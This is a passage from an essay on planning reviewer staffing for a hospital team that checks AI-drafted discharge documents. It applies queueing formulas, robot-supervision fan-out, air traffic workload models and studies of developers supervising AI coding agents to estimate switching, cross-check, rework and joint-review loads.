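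Timing 160 reviews would cut the range in half. One observer watching one reviewer at a time would need about 16 hours, spread over busy and quiet periods. The reviews should also cover many patients and come from several reviewers, since 40 reviews by the fastest person on the team would mostly measure that person's speed.

Rare events take more cases to measure. If no correction reopens another document in a pilot of 60 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, using the common rule of thumb of three divided by the number of cases. At twelve patients an hour, that would mean almost five reopened cases in an eight-hour shift. The planner should enter a range from zero to 5% and keep counting after the pilot ends.

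If the hospital also wants to know whether AI drafts save time, it needs timings from before the system starts, and it should test the recording method early. In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a pilot in primary care, researchers discarded more than 80% of the recordings from consultations without AI, mainly because they were incomplete. They then had to estimate the baseline roughly from the literature and the remaining recordings.

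### Mistakes that make reviews look too short

Clean cases are the easiest to time because they start and finish in one sitting, but a planner who times only those will underestimate the average. If one case in five needs corrections and takes 50 minutes instead of 30, the average is 34 minutes. Removing unusually long times as outliers causes the same underestimate, unless somebody first checks what happened in those cases.

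Timing only the first review of each document leaves out repeat reviews. In the Freiburg study, senior doctors reviewed each letter until they approved it. By the end, letters needed an average of 1.26 rounds of review if the doctor used AI and 1.23 if not, so counting each letter once would miss about one review in five. Later rounds may be shorter, but Heilmeyer and colleagues did not measure how long the senior doctors spent. They found no significant difference between the groups in how the number of rounds changed, so AI did not clearly change the number of reviews.

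A random sample of single documents can give a good average for reading time, but it will rarely include both the medication list and the letter for the same patient, so the planner will rarely see one correction lead to another. The pilot should instead select patients at random and follow each patient's five documents until the last one closes. It should also count the minutes spent by people outside the review team, such as a ward pharmacist who answers questions about doses.

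## Adding time for switching and cross-checking

The baseline allows six minutes for each of the discharge team's documents and no time for switching between them. But reviewers who have several documents open need time to remember where they were, and somebody has to check that the five documents for each patient agree. Robotics researchers have long studied a similar problem, in which one person supervises several machines and can attend to only one at a time.

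### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise. It depends on two times, which *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines for robots. Neglect time is the average time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person must then spend with the robot to get it working well again.

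Suppose a delivery robot can drive for 12 minutes before it needs help, and each time it needs help the operator spends four minutes on it. While it drives, she has time to help three other robots for four minutes each, so she can supervise four in total. The general formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Each of these robots needs the operator for 4 minutes out of every 16, a load of 0.25, so four robots keep her busy all the time. Fan-out is therefore the number of machines at which utilisation reaches 1, which leaves no slack. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard she should have only two robots, because a third would bring her to 75%.

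Crandall and colleagues also cover teams of different robots. Each robot has to manage alone for long enough that the operator can deal with all the others. If one robot can drive alone for only three minutes and another takes four minutes to help, the operator can't supervise both properly, even if the average neglect time looks long enough. Reviewers face the same limit when a patient is about to leave and somebody needs the medication list in five minutes, because the reviewer can't finish two other documents first.

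### When machines have to wait

The simple formula assumes that the operator helps each robot as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell point out that a machine may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed the problem. They call the second cause a loss of situation awareness, meaning that the operator no longer knows what is happening with each machine. Their formula adds the waiting time to the interaction time:

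fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each delivery robot waits two minutes for help, fan-out falls from 4 to 12 / (4 + 2) + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters in an experiment with 12 participants, most of whom had some military or flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft that had to strike targets on a schedule. One 30-minute session had seven events that forced a change of plan, and another had 13. Three participants used each of the four versions of the software. The simplest version showed the schedule as a table, while the most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the participant objected within 30 seconds.

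In the busier session, including the waiting times lowered the predicted number of aircraft per operator by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36%, was with the most automated version, where the operators had the least to do. Lost awareness caused 63% of the waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one.

One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. The operators who used it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that already needed help. Only three people used this version, so the result is weak evidence against workload forecasts in general, but it is a good reason to watch how reviewers use a forecast before relying on it.

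The sample is too small for a planner to use 36% or 67% as a correction for another team. The waiting times also came from people with four aircraft each, and someone with eight would probably have longer queues. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit on the number of vehicles and say it isn't meant to predict the exact number.

The discharge team shouldn't add waiting time to its load, because waiting isn't work. When a robot waits two minutes, its operator may be busy elsewhere or may not have noticed. The Erlang C formula already gives the wait caused by busy reviewers. It leaves out waits caused by lost awareness, since it assumes that a free reviewer always takes the next document immediately.

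For example, suppose a reviewer pauses a letter until a laboratory result arrives. She doesn't notice when it arrives, so the letter is delayed for an hour while three colleagues have nothing to do. Hiring a ninth reviewer wouldn't shorten this delay, but alerting her when the result arrives might.

The simulated aircraft were also independent of each other. An operator could change one aircraft's route without having to change another's, so the fall of up to 67% doesn't include any extra work caused by dependencies between aircraft. A team whose reviews depend on each other has that kind of work as well.

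### When demand grows faster than the number of machines

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows as robots are added. If the robots work independently, ten of them need about ten times as much attention as one. Sycara and Lewis write this as O(n), which means that effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, n. A second operator can then take half of the robots, which halves the first operator's workload.

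When an operator has to coordinate robots, the effort grows faster than the number of robots, which Sycara and Lewis write as O(>n). In their example, two robots push a box. When one robot pushes its corner, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first robot needs attention again. Sycara and Lewis call these "cascading demands". A second operator would help less here than with independent robots, because the two operators would also have to coordinate with each other.

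Some tasks take an operator the same effort for any number of robots. If the robots can coordinate themselves, the operator can draw a search area on a map and send all of them there with one command. Similarly, a reviewer could correct a faulty template once instead of correcting every document that uses it.

Sycara and Lewis present these growth curves as hypotheses and don't measure how much faster the coordinated kind grows. Air traffic control offers a more exact model. Controllers of en route traffic, meaning aircraft between airports, are responsible for blocks of airspace called sectors. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, model how much traffic a sector's controllers can safely handle. Cho (2011) sets out the formulas, which give each kind of work as a fraction of the controller's time. Apart from a background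 term, there are three kinds:

hand-offs = τₜ × N / T

scanning = τᵣ × N / P

conflicts = τ꜀ × (2N² / Q) × Mₕ × Mᵥ × V

N is the number of aircraft in the sector, and each τ is the time one task of that kind takes. T is how long an aircraft stays in the sector, and P is the time between routine checks of an aircraft. Q is the volume of the sector, Mₕ and Mᵥ are the horizontal and vertical distances within which two aircraft count as in conflict, and V is the average speed at which pairs of aircraft approach each other.

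Hand-offs and scanning grow in proportion to the number of aircraft, N. Conflicts grow roughly with N² because each one involves a pair of aircraft.

Suppose, for illustration, that with ten aircraft, hand-offs and scanning take 30% of a controller's time and conflicts take 10%. With 20 aircraft, hand-offs and scanning double to 60% and conflicts quadruple to 40%, so the controller is fully busy. A planner who scaled up the ten-aircraft total of 40% in proportion would expect the controller to reach full capacity only at 25 aircraft.

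The conflict term matters more in some cases than in others. Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) report in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* that the US Federal Aviation Administration's model at the time counted only hand-off work. It was accurate for most sectors but overestimated the capacity of small and large ones. Welch (2015) found that conflict work dominates in very small sectors. A planner can therefore sometimes ignore pairs and still get a good answer, but should first check whether the team is an exception.

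Nobody timed all of these tasks directly, which weakens the evidence. Andrews and Welch (2009) estimated the unknown values in their model by adjusting them until the calculated capacities fitted the busiest traffic observed in each sector. They report that the result was more accurate than the operational model. This supports including conflict work, but it is weaker evidence for exactly how many seconds a conflict takes. Review teams can avoid this weakness by timing their own cross-checks.

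### What developers report about supervising AI agents

Software developers who run several AI coding agents at once resemble the discharge team more than pilots or controllers do, because they read AI output and one agent's code may conflict with another's.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with agents and asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervised. The developers treated monitoring an agent and waiting for it as separate activities. While they waited, some planned the next task or supervised another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube. This waiting corresponds to neglect time, so planners who assume that people spend all of it on other reviews will overestimate how many agents each person can supervise.

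Park and colleagues' framework also includes planning, reviewing, correcting the agent, fixing things by hand and updating shared instructions. A manager who times only the final review would miss most of this work. The study describes how the activities connect but doesn't report how many minutes they take, which a staffing estimate would need.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several agents. Eight usually had three sessions open at once. To keep this manageable, 11 of the 14 divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. In our terms, they tried to make concurrent work independent before starting it. One said that when agents had overlapping work in the same project, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another.

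Long and colleagues then built a tool that shows which tasks depend on each other, records what each agent has done and signals when one needs attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who had up to 20 minutes to complete six small coding tasks with the tool and another six without it. With the tool, the developers:

- completed 63% more tasks per minute
- used 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, up from 2.31
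- rated the disruption from switching at 2.7 out of 7, down from 4.5
- were much more likely to say they noticed when an agent had finished or needed help.

These results suggest that better software can reduce switching time and lost awareness. They don't show that one person can review 63% more output, because neither condition required the developers to review code. The developers didn't feel significantly more in control, and nine of the 16 said the tool made no difference to how easily they could verify the output. Two said that checking each session by hand had helped them remember what the agents were doing, so some switching time may be useful. A team that removes it should check whether its reviewers still understand the case.

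*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 203 developers, provides the best evidence that supervising agents can be tiring even when the agents save work. In the survey, 83% said that agents reduced their workload. But half of all respondents reported a lighter workload and also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Reviewing code they hadn't written and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents were among the activities rated most demanding.

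Half of the respondents also agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was somewhat more common among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks, but the correlation was weak and the survey can't show which came first. The respondents were volunteers describing their own work, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. Still, I think Wu and colleagues are right to advise managers to count supervision as work and leave enough time for review.

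### Adding switching time to the load

The discharge team can calculate its switching load in the same way as its reading load:

switching load = documents per hour × switches per document × minutes per switch / 60

Suppose a reviewer leaves and returns to each document once on average and needs one minute to recover the context. The switching load is then 60 × 1 × 1 / 60 = 1, which raises the total load from 6 to 7.

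Adding one minute per document makes waits much longer. With eight reviewers, utilisation rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and the average wait, by the Erlang C formula, rises from 1.1 minutes to 4.4. About 15% of documents, or nine an hour, would wait longer than the ten-minute limit, up from fewer than one an hour.

The minute per switch is an invented figure, and a real team will find its own switching time hard to measure. Cummings and Mitchell's software recorded when an operator turned to an aircraft, but it couldn't detect when she had understood the situation and started to solve the problem, so they couldn't separate switching time from the rest of the interaction.

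A review team can estimate switching time indirectly. If a letter takes six minutes to review in one sitting and seven when the reviewer leaves and returns once, the switch adds about a minute. The comparison should use documents of the same type and similar difficulty. Reviewers are more likely to put a difficult document aside, so the estimate would otherwise include the extra time those documents take.

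Switching time is also easy to count twice. If a team adds up all the minutes that people spend on a document until it closes, the total already includes the time they needed to find their place again. The planner should add a separate minute for switching only if the six-minute average came from uninterrupted reviews.

### Adding cross-checks to the load

A cross-check compares two outputs of one case for consistency. The discharge team's five documents form ten pairs. If comparing each pair takes half a minute, cross-checking takes five minutes per patient. At twelve patients an hour, that is 60 minutes of work every hour, which adds another 1 to the load.

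| Work | Calculation | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 60 documents × 6 minutes | 6 |
| Switching | 60 documents × 1 minute | 1 |
| Cross-checks | 12 patients × 10 pairs × 0.5 minutes | 1 |
| Total | 480 minutes per hour | 8 |

Eight reviewers would now be busy all the time, and their backlog would grow without limit. A ninth reviewer would stop this growth. But if we treat each document as an eight-minute review, the average wait would still be about 5.2 minutes, and 19% of documents would wait longer than ten minutes.

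When the hospital gets busier, the added load depends on whether there are more patients or more documents per patient. If the number of patients doubles, every row in the table doubles and the load becomes 16. If there are still twelve patients an hour but each needs ten documents, reading and switching also double, to 14 in total. But ten documents form 45 pairs, so the load from cross-checks rises from 1 to 4.5 and the total becomes 18.5. Both cases produce 120 documents an hour, so a planner can't work out the load from the number of documents alone.

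### When counting pairs overstates the work

A pair of documents needs cross-checking only if the two could contradict each other. The team's 60 documents an hour form 1,770 pairs, but only 120 of these are within the same patient's case. The air traffic model makes a similar allowance, since a pair of aircraft at opposite ends of a large sector rarely needs the controller to do anything.

The dependency map showed that even within a case, only six of the ten pairs need comparing. Comparing those six at half a minute each would add 0.6 to the load instead of 1. With nine reviewers, this would reduce the average wait from 5.2 minutes to 2.9.

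The reading time may also already include cross-checks. A reviewer who has just approved the medication list can often check the doses in the letter while reading it, which is one reason to give a whole case to one reviewer. If the pilot timed people who worked this way, adding half a minute per pair for cross-checking would count the same work twice.

Counting pairs can understate the work too. Half a minute may be enough to see that two documents give the same dose, but not to decide whether the planned blood tests make sense for that combination of medicines. The safest approach is to time all the cross-checks for a sample of patients and divide the total by the number of patients, so the planner doesn't need to know how many pairs the reviewers compared.

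The discharge team should keep the full 1 for now. The shorter set of six comparisons works best once the medication list is final, but when several reviewers share a case, one of them will often check the letter before then. The planner can lower the figure once the team's timings show that cross-checks take less than five minutes per patient.

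## Adding time for corrections that reopen other reviews

The load of 8 covers one review of each document, plus the related switching and cross-checks. It doesn't cover the reviews that a correction reopens, and those reviews can lead to more corrections.

### The rework multiplier

Suppose a review leads to a correction with probability p, and each correction causes m further reviews on average. N first reviews then cause pmN further reviews. If these are just as likely to lead to corrections, they cause another (pm)²N, and so on:

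total reviews = N × (1 + pm + (pm)² + …) = N / (1 − pm)

The factor 1/(1 − pm) is the rework multiplier. With it, 100 first reviews become about 111 reviews in total if pm is 0.1, 200 if it is 0.5, and 1,000 if it is 0.9. Once pm reaches 1, every finished review creates at least one new review on average, so the team can't catch up no matter how many people it hires.

Chan, Yom-Tov and Escobar (2014) prove the version with m = 1 in *When to Use Speedup*, where a customer who has finished service comes back with probability p. The number of servers must exceed the arrival rate times the service time, divided by 1 − p. The proof treats customers as a steady flow and ignores random variation, so it gives the minimum number of servers but not the waiting time. It also shows that the delay before a return doesn't affect the average load. A letter that comes back after three hours takes as much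 work as one that comes back after three minutes, although it may come back at a busier time of day.

Return rates in practice can be high enough to matter. In the Freiburg study, AI-assisted letters averaged 1.26 rounds of review. Assuming m = 1 and a constant return rate, about 21% of reviews sent the letter back.

### The discharge team's corrections

Suppose reviewers correct 10% of the discharge team's 60 documents an hour, or six documents. After each correction, someone spends six minutes re-reading the corrected document and three minutes on each of two related documents. The six-minute average for a first review already includes writing the correction, and the re-review times include the time needed to find one's place again. Each correction therefore adds 12 minutes of work, so six corrections add 72 minutes an hour, or 1.2 to the load.

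This assumes that re-reviews never find anything new. If they also lead to corrections 10% of the time, pm is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The six corrections become 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6, and the added load is about 1.7. The difference is small at this correction rate, but it grows quickly:

| Correction rate | Total reviews per hour | Load from rework |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 86 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 150 | 6.0 |
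| 30% | 600 | 36 |
| 33⅓% or more | no limit | no limit |

At a correction rate of 20%, rework takes as much time as the first reading of all the documents. With three re-reviews per correction, the limit for the correction rate is one third.

The discharge team will use 1.2 for now, because a re-review checks a known change and should find fewer new errors than a first review. This raises the total load from 8 to 9.2, so nine reviewers can no longer keep up. The planner should keep 1.7 as a high estimate until the team counts how often re-reviews lead to further corrections.

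A pilot will give only a rough correction rate. If reviewers correct 30 of 300 documents, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 6.5% to 13.5%, and the full formula then gives a rework load between 1.0 and 2.7. The real range is wider, because errors in the same patient's documents tend to occur together. A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers are skimming and missing errors.

As with switching time, the planner should add no time for rework if the minutes per document already include all work done until the document closed.

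### Which documents a correction reopens

The dependency map can reduce m. Without it, a cautious team might re-read all five documents in full after every correction. Each correction would then take 30 minutes instead of 12, and six corrections an hour would add 3 to the load. If those re-reviews also led to corrections 10% of the time, pm would be 0.5 and the addition would be 6.

Factories also have to choose between restarting a process and repeating only the operation that failed. In an example from *Heavy traffic analysis of roving server networks* (2016), a product goes through three operations before packaging, and a failure at any of them sends it back to the first. Each operation in the example fails 1% of the time, so a product needs about 3.06 operations on average, and restarting adds little work. At a 10% failure rate, it would need about 3.7, compared with 3.3 if workers repeated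 only the failed operation.

Half of the rework load of 1.2 comes from re-reading related documents, which the team could also avoid by changing the order of reviews. If the team always settled the medication list before anyone opened the letter, a correction to the list wouldn't reopen the letter. Doing this for every dependency would cut the rework load to 0.6, but patients would wait longer because reviewers couldn't work on related documents at the same time.

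The multiplier also treats all documents alike, which can make the limit look closer than it is. On the discharge team's map, the medication list affects the letter, but the letter doesn't affect the list. If corrections only reopened the corrected document and those that depend on it, each chain would soon run out of new documents to reopen. Even at a correction rate of 40%, the list would need only 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, reviews on average. But a reviewer who notices a discontinued drug in the letter will send the medication list back, and the corrected list may reopen the letter and the summary. Before relying on the lower estimate, the planner should check the log for cases where reviewing one document led to a correction in a document it depends on.

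### Errors that come back after approval

In the cases covered so far, reviewers found every error that led to rework. But some errors pass review and come back later as complaints or repairs, which can take far longer than a second review. Bartolucci and Vivo (May 2026) built their queueing model around these errors.

In the model, a person handles each task either manually or with an AI draft. The AI-assisted route takes some review time, plus repair time if an error escapes:

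average time = review time + chance of escape × average repair time

Longer review lowers the chance of escape, but each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some errors may escape any amount of review. The average wait before somebody starts a task is

U / (1 − U) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average time per task

where U is utilisation and c² is the squared coefficient of variation, meaning the variance of the task times divided by the square of their average. If every task takes equally long, c² is zero. A few very long tasks make it large.

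In this example, one reviewer receives a task every 20 minutes on average. Manual work takes 10 minutes on average, with a c² of 0.25. With AI, each task takes four minutes, but 5% of tasks take another 80 minutes because an error went undetected.

| | Manual | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Utilisation | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| c² | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Average wait | 6.3 minutes | 15.3 minutes |

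AI saves the reviewer two minutes per task, so she is busy for less of the day. But the average wait more than doubles, because about four other tasks arrive while she spends 84 minutes on one bad task.

The delay comes more from the length of individual repairs than from their total time. If 10% of tasks took an extra 40 minutes, the average time per task would still be eight minutes, but the wait would be only 8.7 minutes.

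Bartolucci and Vivo derive the exact condition under which AI shortens the wait:

(1 + c² with AI) / (1 + c² manual) < (manual time / AI time)² × (1 − U with AI) / (1 − U manual)

The left side measures how much more uneven the work becomes with AI. The right side is how much extra unevenness the time savings can offset. In the example, the left side is 4.6 and the right side is about 1.9, so AI makes the wait longer. For the AI and manual waits to be equal, the share of tasks with escaped errors would have to fall from 5% to about 2.3%.

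AI compares better with manual work when the reviewer is busier. If tasks arrived every 11 minutes, both methods would give an average wait of about an hour. If they arrived more often, AI would give the shorter wait, because manual work would take nearly all of her time. If they arrived every nine minutes, she couldn't keep up manually and would need to handle more than half of the tasks with AI to stop the backlog from growing. AI can therefore increase the amount of work a team can handle but still make people wait longer on an ordinary day.

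These results are theorems about a simplified queue. Bartolucci and Vivo chose illustrative numbers and didn't measure a real team. Counting each repair as part of the original task matters little here. If the repairs instead came back later as separate 80-minute jobs, the average wait for the next job would still be about 14 minutes.

How she chooses what to work on next matters much more. If she could pause a repair whenever a new draft arrived, drafts would wait about half a minute on average, but repairs would take longer to finish and she would lose time switching between tasks. A larger team would also have shorter waits because, in a team of eight, seven people can keep working while one makes a repair. The waits in the table therefore apply only to someone who works alone.

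A short pilot can easily miss the repairs. If 5% of tasks go wrong, a sample of 40 has a 13% chance of containing none, and the planner would then record an average of four minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo recommend following tasks after handoff for long enough to catch rare repairs. They also warn that AI will look cheaper than it is if another department or the customer deals with the errors. The discharge reviewers' log, for example, may never include a pharmacy's call about a wrong dose or a patient's return to hospital.

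### When a longer first review saves time

If escaped errors are expensive, a team may be able to reduce its total work by reading more slowly. Suppose the lone reviewer could choose between three review times, with these invented escape rates:

| Review time | Errors that escape | Average total time | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 5% | 8.0 minutes | 15.3 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 2% | 7.6 minutes | 7.4 minutes |
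| 10 minutes | 1% | 10.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

Two more minutes of review would save 0.4 minutes per task overall and cut the wait in half. Another four minutes would take more time than they saved.

*The Production of Service* (Zychlinski and Gurvich, *Stochastic Systems*, June 2026) studies this trade-off in general, with heavy-equipment maintenance as its main example. In the model, work gradually raises an item's quality score, with random setbacks, until the score reaches a target and the item leaves. A higher target takes longer to reach but makes the item less likely to come back. The average number of visits is 1/(1 − p), the same multiplier as before with m = 1. Zychlinski and Gurvich prove that total work falls and then rises as the target goes up, so setting the target too low or too high wastes time.

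The proof works when every item would come back if nobody worked on it. Zychlinski and Gurvich state the result more generally, but if some items would never come back, their formula gives the least total work when nobody does anything. This is a serious problem for applying the result to oversight, because an error that never comes back to the team may still have harmed a patient.

Even when every neglected item returns, the target that minimises work is a poor standard for safety. Solving their equation for that case gives a return rate of about 28% at that target. A repair shop might accept that rate if returns only added labour, but a hospital couldn't. It should first decide how many errors it can tolerate, then look for the way to meet that limit with the least work.

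Zychlinski and Gurvich also consider work that passes through two stations, such as a record check followed by a final approval. If effort at one station can fully replace effort at the other, the cheapest design may use only one station. If each makes the other more effective, both are needed, and removing one person from the first may require adding more than one at the second. *The Production of Service* sets the same target for every visit, even though a returned item has already had something wrong with it and may deserve a closer look.

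Reading everything more slowly probably wouldn't save the discharge team time. One extra minute per document adds 1 to the load, and all the rework adds only 1.2, so the extra minute would have to prevent five sixths of the rework to break even. An extra minute on the medication list alone adds only 0.2. If errors in the list cause half of the rework, that minute needs to prevent only a third of that half, by catching errors before colleagues approve other documents that repeat them. The hospital may still want longer reviews of everything because they catch more errors, but it should then plan for the additional time.

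### When hurrying creates more work

Teams under pressure usually speed up. Chan and colleagues model a service in which staff work faster once the number of people needing service reaches a threshold, and rushed customers are more likely to return. Whether speeding up helps depends on how it changes the time per visit divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability that a customer returns after a visit.

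Suppose each review, including a return, takes six minutes and has a 10% chance of leading to a return. Each document then takes an average of 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7 minutes. If reviewers cut each review to five minutes, they save time only if the return rate stays below 25%. At 30%, the average rises to 7.1 minutes per document. If 60 documents arrive each hour, seven reviewers can just keep up with six-minute reviews, but they would fall steadily behind with five-minute reviews and a 30% return rate.

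When hurrying does raise total work, a service can also get stuck in an overloaded state. Chan and colleagues show that the same staff and arrival rate can produce two stable situations, one calm and one overloaded. In the overloaded one, rushed customers keep coming back, so the staff keep rushing. In one of their simulations, the number of people needing service at a time stayed at about 24 for roughly 220 days, then rose to around 40 with no change in the arrival rate. A manager who saw only the second period might conclude that demand had grown.

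Zychlinski and Gurvich cite a 2012 study by Kc and Terwiesch, which found that intensive care units discharged patients earlier when beds were scarce and that more of those patients later came back. This is some evidence from outside the models of a general link between hurrying and returns. But discharging a patient early is very different from skimming a letter, so a review team can't learn much about its own return rate from the size of the effect.

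A review team can look for the same pattern in its log by comparing documents first read in busy hours with similar documents first read in quiet ones. If the busy-hour documents have shorter first reviews but take more total review time by the time they close, hurrying is adding to the load. The comparison should include errors that the wards and pharmacies report later, since a rushed reviewer's mistakes may never come back to the review team.

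## Planning reviews that need several people or several approvals

The discharge team's load of 9.2 is based on minutes of work, so it doesn't show whether the right people are free at the same time. This matters for joint reviews, such as a referral that needs a doctor and a pharmacist together. If the only pharmacist on duty is busy 80% of the time, about four in five of these referrals will wait for her, however many doctors are free. Delays also build up when a hospital releases a patient's documents only after reviewers have approved all five.

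### Why three specialists finish less than their hours suggest

Take three specialists, A, B and C, and a set of three joint reviews that last an hour each. Each person has two hours of work per set, so a planner who adds up hours would expect the team to finish a set every two hours. It actually needs three, because any two of the reviews share a person and only one can run at a time:

| Hour | Joint review | Idle |
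|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C |
| 2 | B and C | A |
| 3 | C and A | B |

Everyone is idle a third of the time, but a free person never has a free partner. If a new set arrived every two and a half hours, the work would add up to only 80% of each person's time, but the backlog would still grow by one set every 15 hours.

Gurvich and Van Mieghem (2015), in *Collaboration and Multitasking in Networks*, call this "unavoidable bottleneck idleness". The bottleneck is the person or role with the most work per set, and planners usually assume that it determines how much the team can finish. Gurvich and Van Mieghem show that a team can be slower than its bottleneck only when some tasks need several people at once, the same people are needed for several tasks, and nobody can work on two tasks at the same time. If A, B and C could each give half their attention to each of their two reviews, all three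 reviews could run side by side at half speed and finish in two hours. Unlike a computer network, a pharmacist can't divide their capacity this way.

The loss can grow in proportion to the number of joint tasks. Suppose there are four one-hour reviews, and each pair of reviews shares a different specialist. Each of the six specialists has two hours of work, but the reviews take four hours because no two can happen at the same time.

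Idle time also doesn't reliably show how many hours a manager can cut. If the three specialists received a set every four hours, each would be idle for two of those hours, but the manager could cut only one because the reviews would still occupy the other three.

### Which assignments avoid the loss

Suppose A and B do a one-hour review together and then one hour each alone. Each has two hours of work, and they finish in two hours because they can do the solo reviews at the same time. Adding up each person's hours gives the right finishing time here.

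Gurvich and Van Mieghem prove that it always does when the assignments are nested. The simplest nested arrangement is a hierarchy, in which smaller groups are drawn from larger ones. For example, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse discuss a difficult case, the doctor and pharmacist check its medicines, and each of the three then works alone. People no longer hold each other up once they have finished all their shared work, so the nurse is free after the discussion and the other two are free after the medicine check.

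The three specialists' reviews form a loop instead, and no one takes part in all of them. Some loops cause no delay. If four specialists have equally long joint reviews AB, BC, CD and DA, then AB can run alongside CD, and BC alongside DA. A loop also causes no delay if one person attends every review in it, because that person's hours then determine how long the reviews take. If a loop has an odd number of reviews and no one attends all of them, the planner should write out a timetable before relying on the total hours.

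Like the rework multiplier, these results set a limit on what a team can finish but don't give waiting times.

### More people in each role

With two people in each of the three roles, all three joint reviews can run at once and the team finishes a set every hour, so doubling the staff triples the output. With three people in each role, the team has nine people who work in pairs, so at least one is always left over. It can finish 1.33 sets an hour, 11% less than the 1.5 calculated from total hours.

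Gurvich and Van Mieghem stress that larger teams can still have this problem. In one of their examples, a team of 1,805 people can't quite handle the work that its hours should cover, though the shortfall is at most about 0.03% of capacity. They also prove that the share of capacity lost shrinks towards zero as a team grows in fixed proportions. I would therefore worry mainly about roles with only one or a few people on duty, such as the pharmacist on a night shift.

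### Which reviews should come first

A safe set of assignments can still lose capacity if people do their reviews in the wrong order. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist each have both individual and joint reviews, and always do the individual ones first. They can then do a joint review only when neither has any individual reviews left.

Let x be the share of each person's time that individual reviews need, and suppose joint reviews need the same share. Both people are free of individual work for (1 − x)² of the time, so they can keep up only if:

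x < (1 − x)²

The limit on x is about 0.382. Each person is then busy 2x, or 76.4%, of the time, and any more work makes the joint queue grow indefinitely. In a second paper with the same main title, Gurvich and Van Mieghem calculate this 23.6% loss and recommend the opposite order, giving the highest priority to the tasks that need the most people.

Their rule recovers the full capacity under two conditions. The assignments must be hierarchical, and people must be able to drop individual work as soon as a joint review arrives and resume it later without loss. If they have to finish what they are doing, whoever finishes first waits for the other. In Gurvich and Van Mieghem's simulation, this waiting meant each person could be busy only about 90% of the time.

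In practice, interruptions take up time because people have to switch between tasks. Gurvich, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaboration, Interruptions and Changeover Times*, combined direct observation of hospital doctors with pager logs. They estimated that switching took five minutes per patient per day, a fifth of the time doctors spent on each patient. With 14 patients, that is more than an hour a day. A team that interrupts people for every joint review should therefore include the extra switching time in its workload.

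Gurvich and Van Mieghem also offer a compromise for work that people can't interrupt. The team lets joint reviews accumulate to a set number, then both people finish their current item, meet and clear the joint queue. Suppose the two are each 95% busy and split their time equally between joint and individual work. By Gurvich and Van Mieghem's formula, if they met for every joint review, they would spend about 8% of their time waiting for each other, more than the 5% they have to spare. Meeting only after five reviews have accumulated would reduce this to about 2%.

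Joint reviews wait longer when they are batched. If three arrive an hour, the first in a batch of five will wait an average of 80 minutes for the other four. A team with urgent documents should also set a maximum wait, so that people meet even if the batch is small.

### Waiting for the last of several approvals

Now suppose each document needs only one reviewer, but the hospital releases a case only when all five of its documents are approved. Five reviewers start at the same time, and their review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones) with an average of six minutes. The last review finishes after 13.7 minutes on average.

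With five reviews in progress, the first finishes after an average of 6/5, or 1.2 minutes. Four are left, so the next takes another 6/4, or 1.5 minutes. The remaining gaps average 2, 3 and 6 minutes. In general, for n reviews:

average time until the last approval = average review time × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

A patient can't get their papers until the slowest of the five reviews is finished. About 81% of single reviews finish within ten minutes, but the chance that all five do is only about 35% (0.81⁵). A hospital that tracks only individual documents could therefore report good times even though most patients wait more than ten minutes for their papers.

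The delay grows slowly as the number of documents increases. Ten reviewers with ten documents would finish after 17.6 minutes on average. Variation in review times matters more. If every review took exactly six minutes, all five would finish after six minutes. If review times were spread evenly between four and eight minutes, the last would finish after about 7.3. The delay is also smaller when a complicated patient makes all five reviews slow, because the reviews then finish closer together.

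The 13.7 minutes also applies only when all five reviewers are free at once, which is often not the case. Search engines have the same problem when they send a query to many servers and need an answer from each. *Capacity Planning for Vertical Search Engines* (2010) multiplies the average time at one server, including its queue, by the same sum of fractions to get an upper bound on the average time for the whole query. Suppose five specialists each review one document per patient, and patients arrive at random, six an hour on average. Each specialist is busy 60% of the time, and a document takes 15 minutes on average, including the wait. The average case then takes between 15 and 34 minutes.

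Reviewers should move on to another case when they finish, even if colleagues are still working. *Non-Asymptotic Delay Bounds for (k,l) Fork-Join Systems and Multi-Stage Fork-Join Networks* (2015) explains that a system loses capacity when all parts of a job must start together, because whoever finishes early has to wait for the slowest. Five reviewers who move on can finish ten cases an hour, but only about 4.4 if they all wait for the last approval before starting the next case.

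### Changing how the team works

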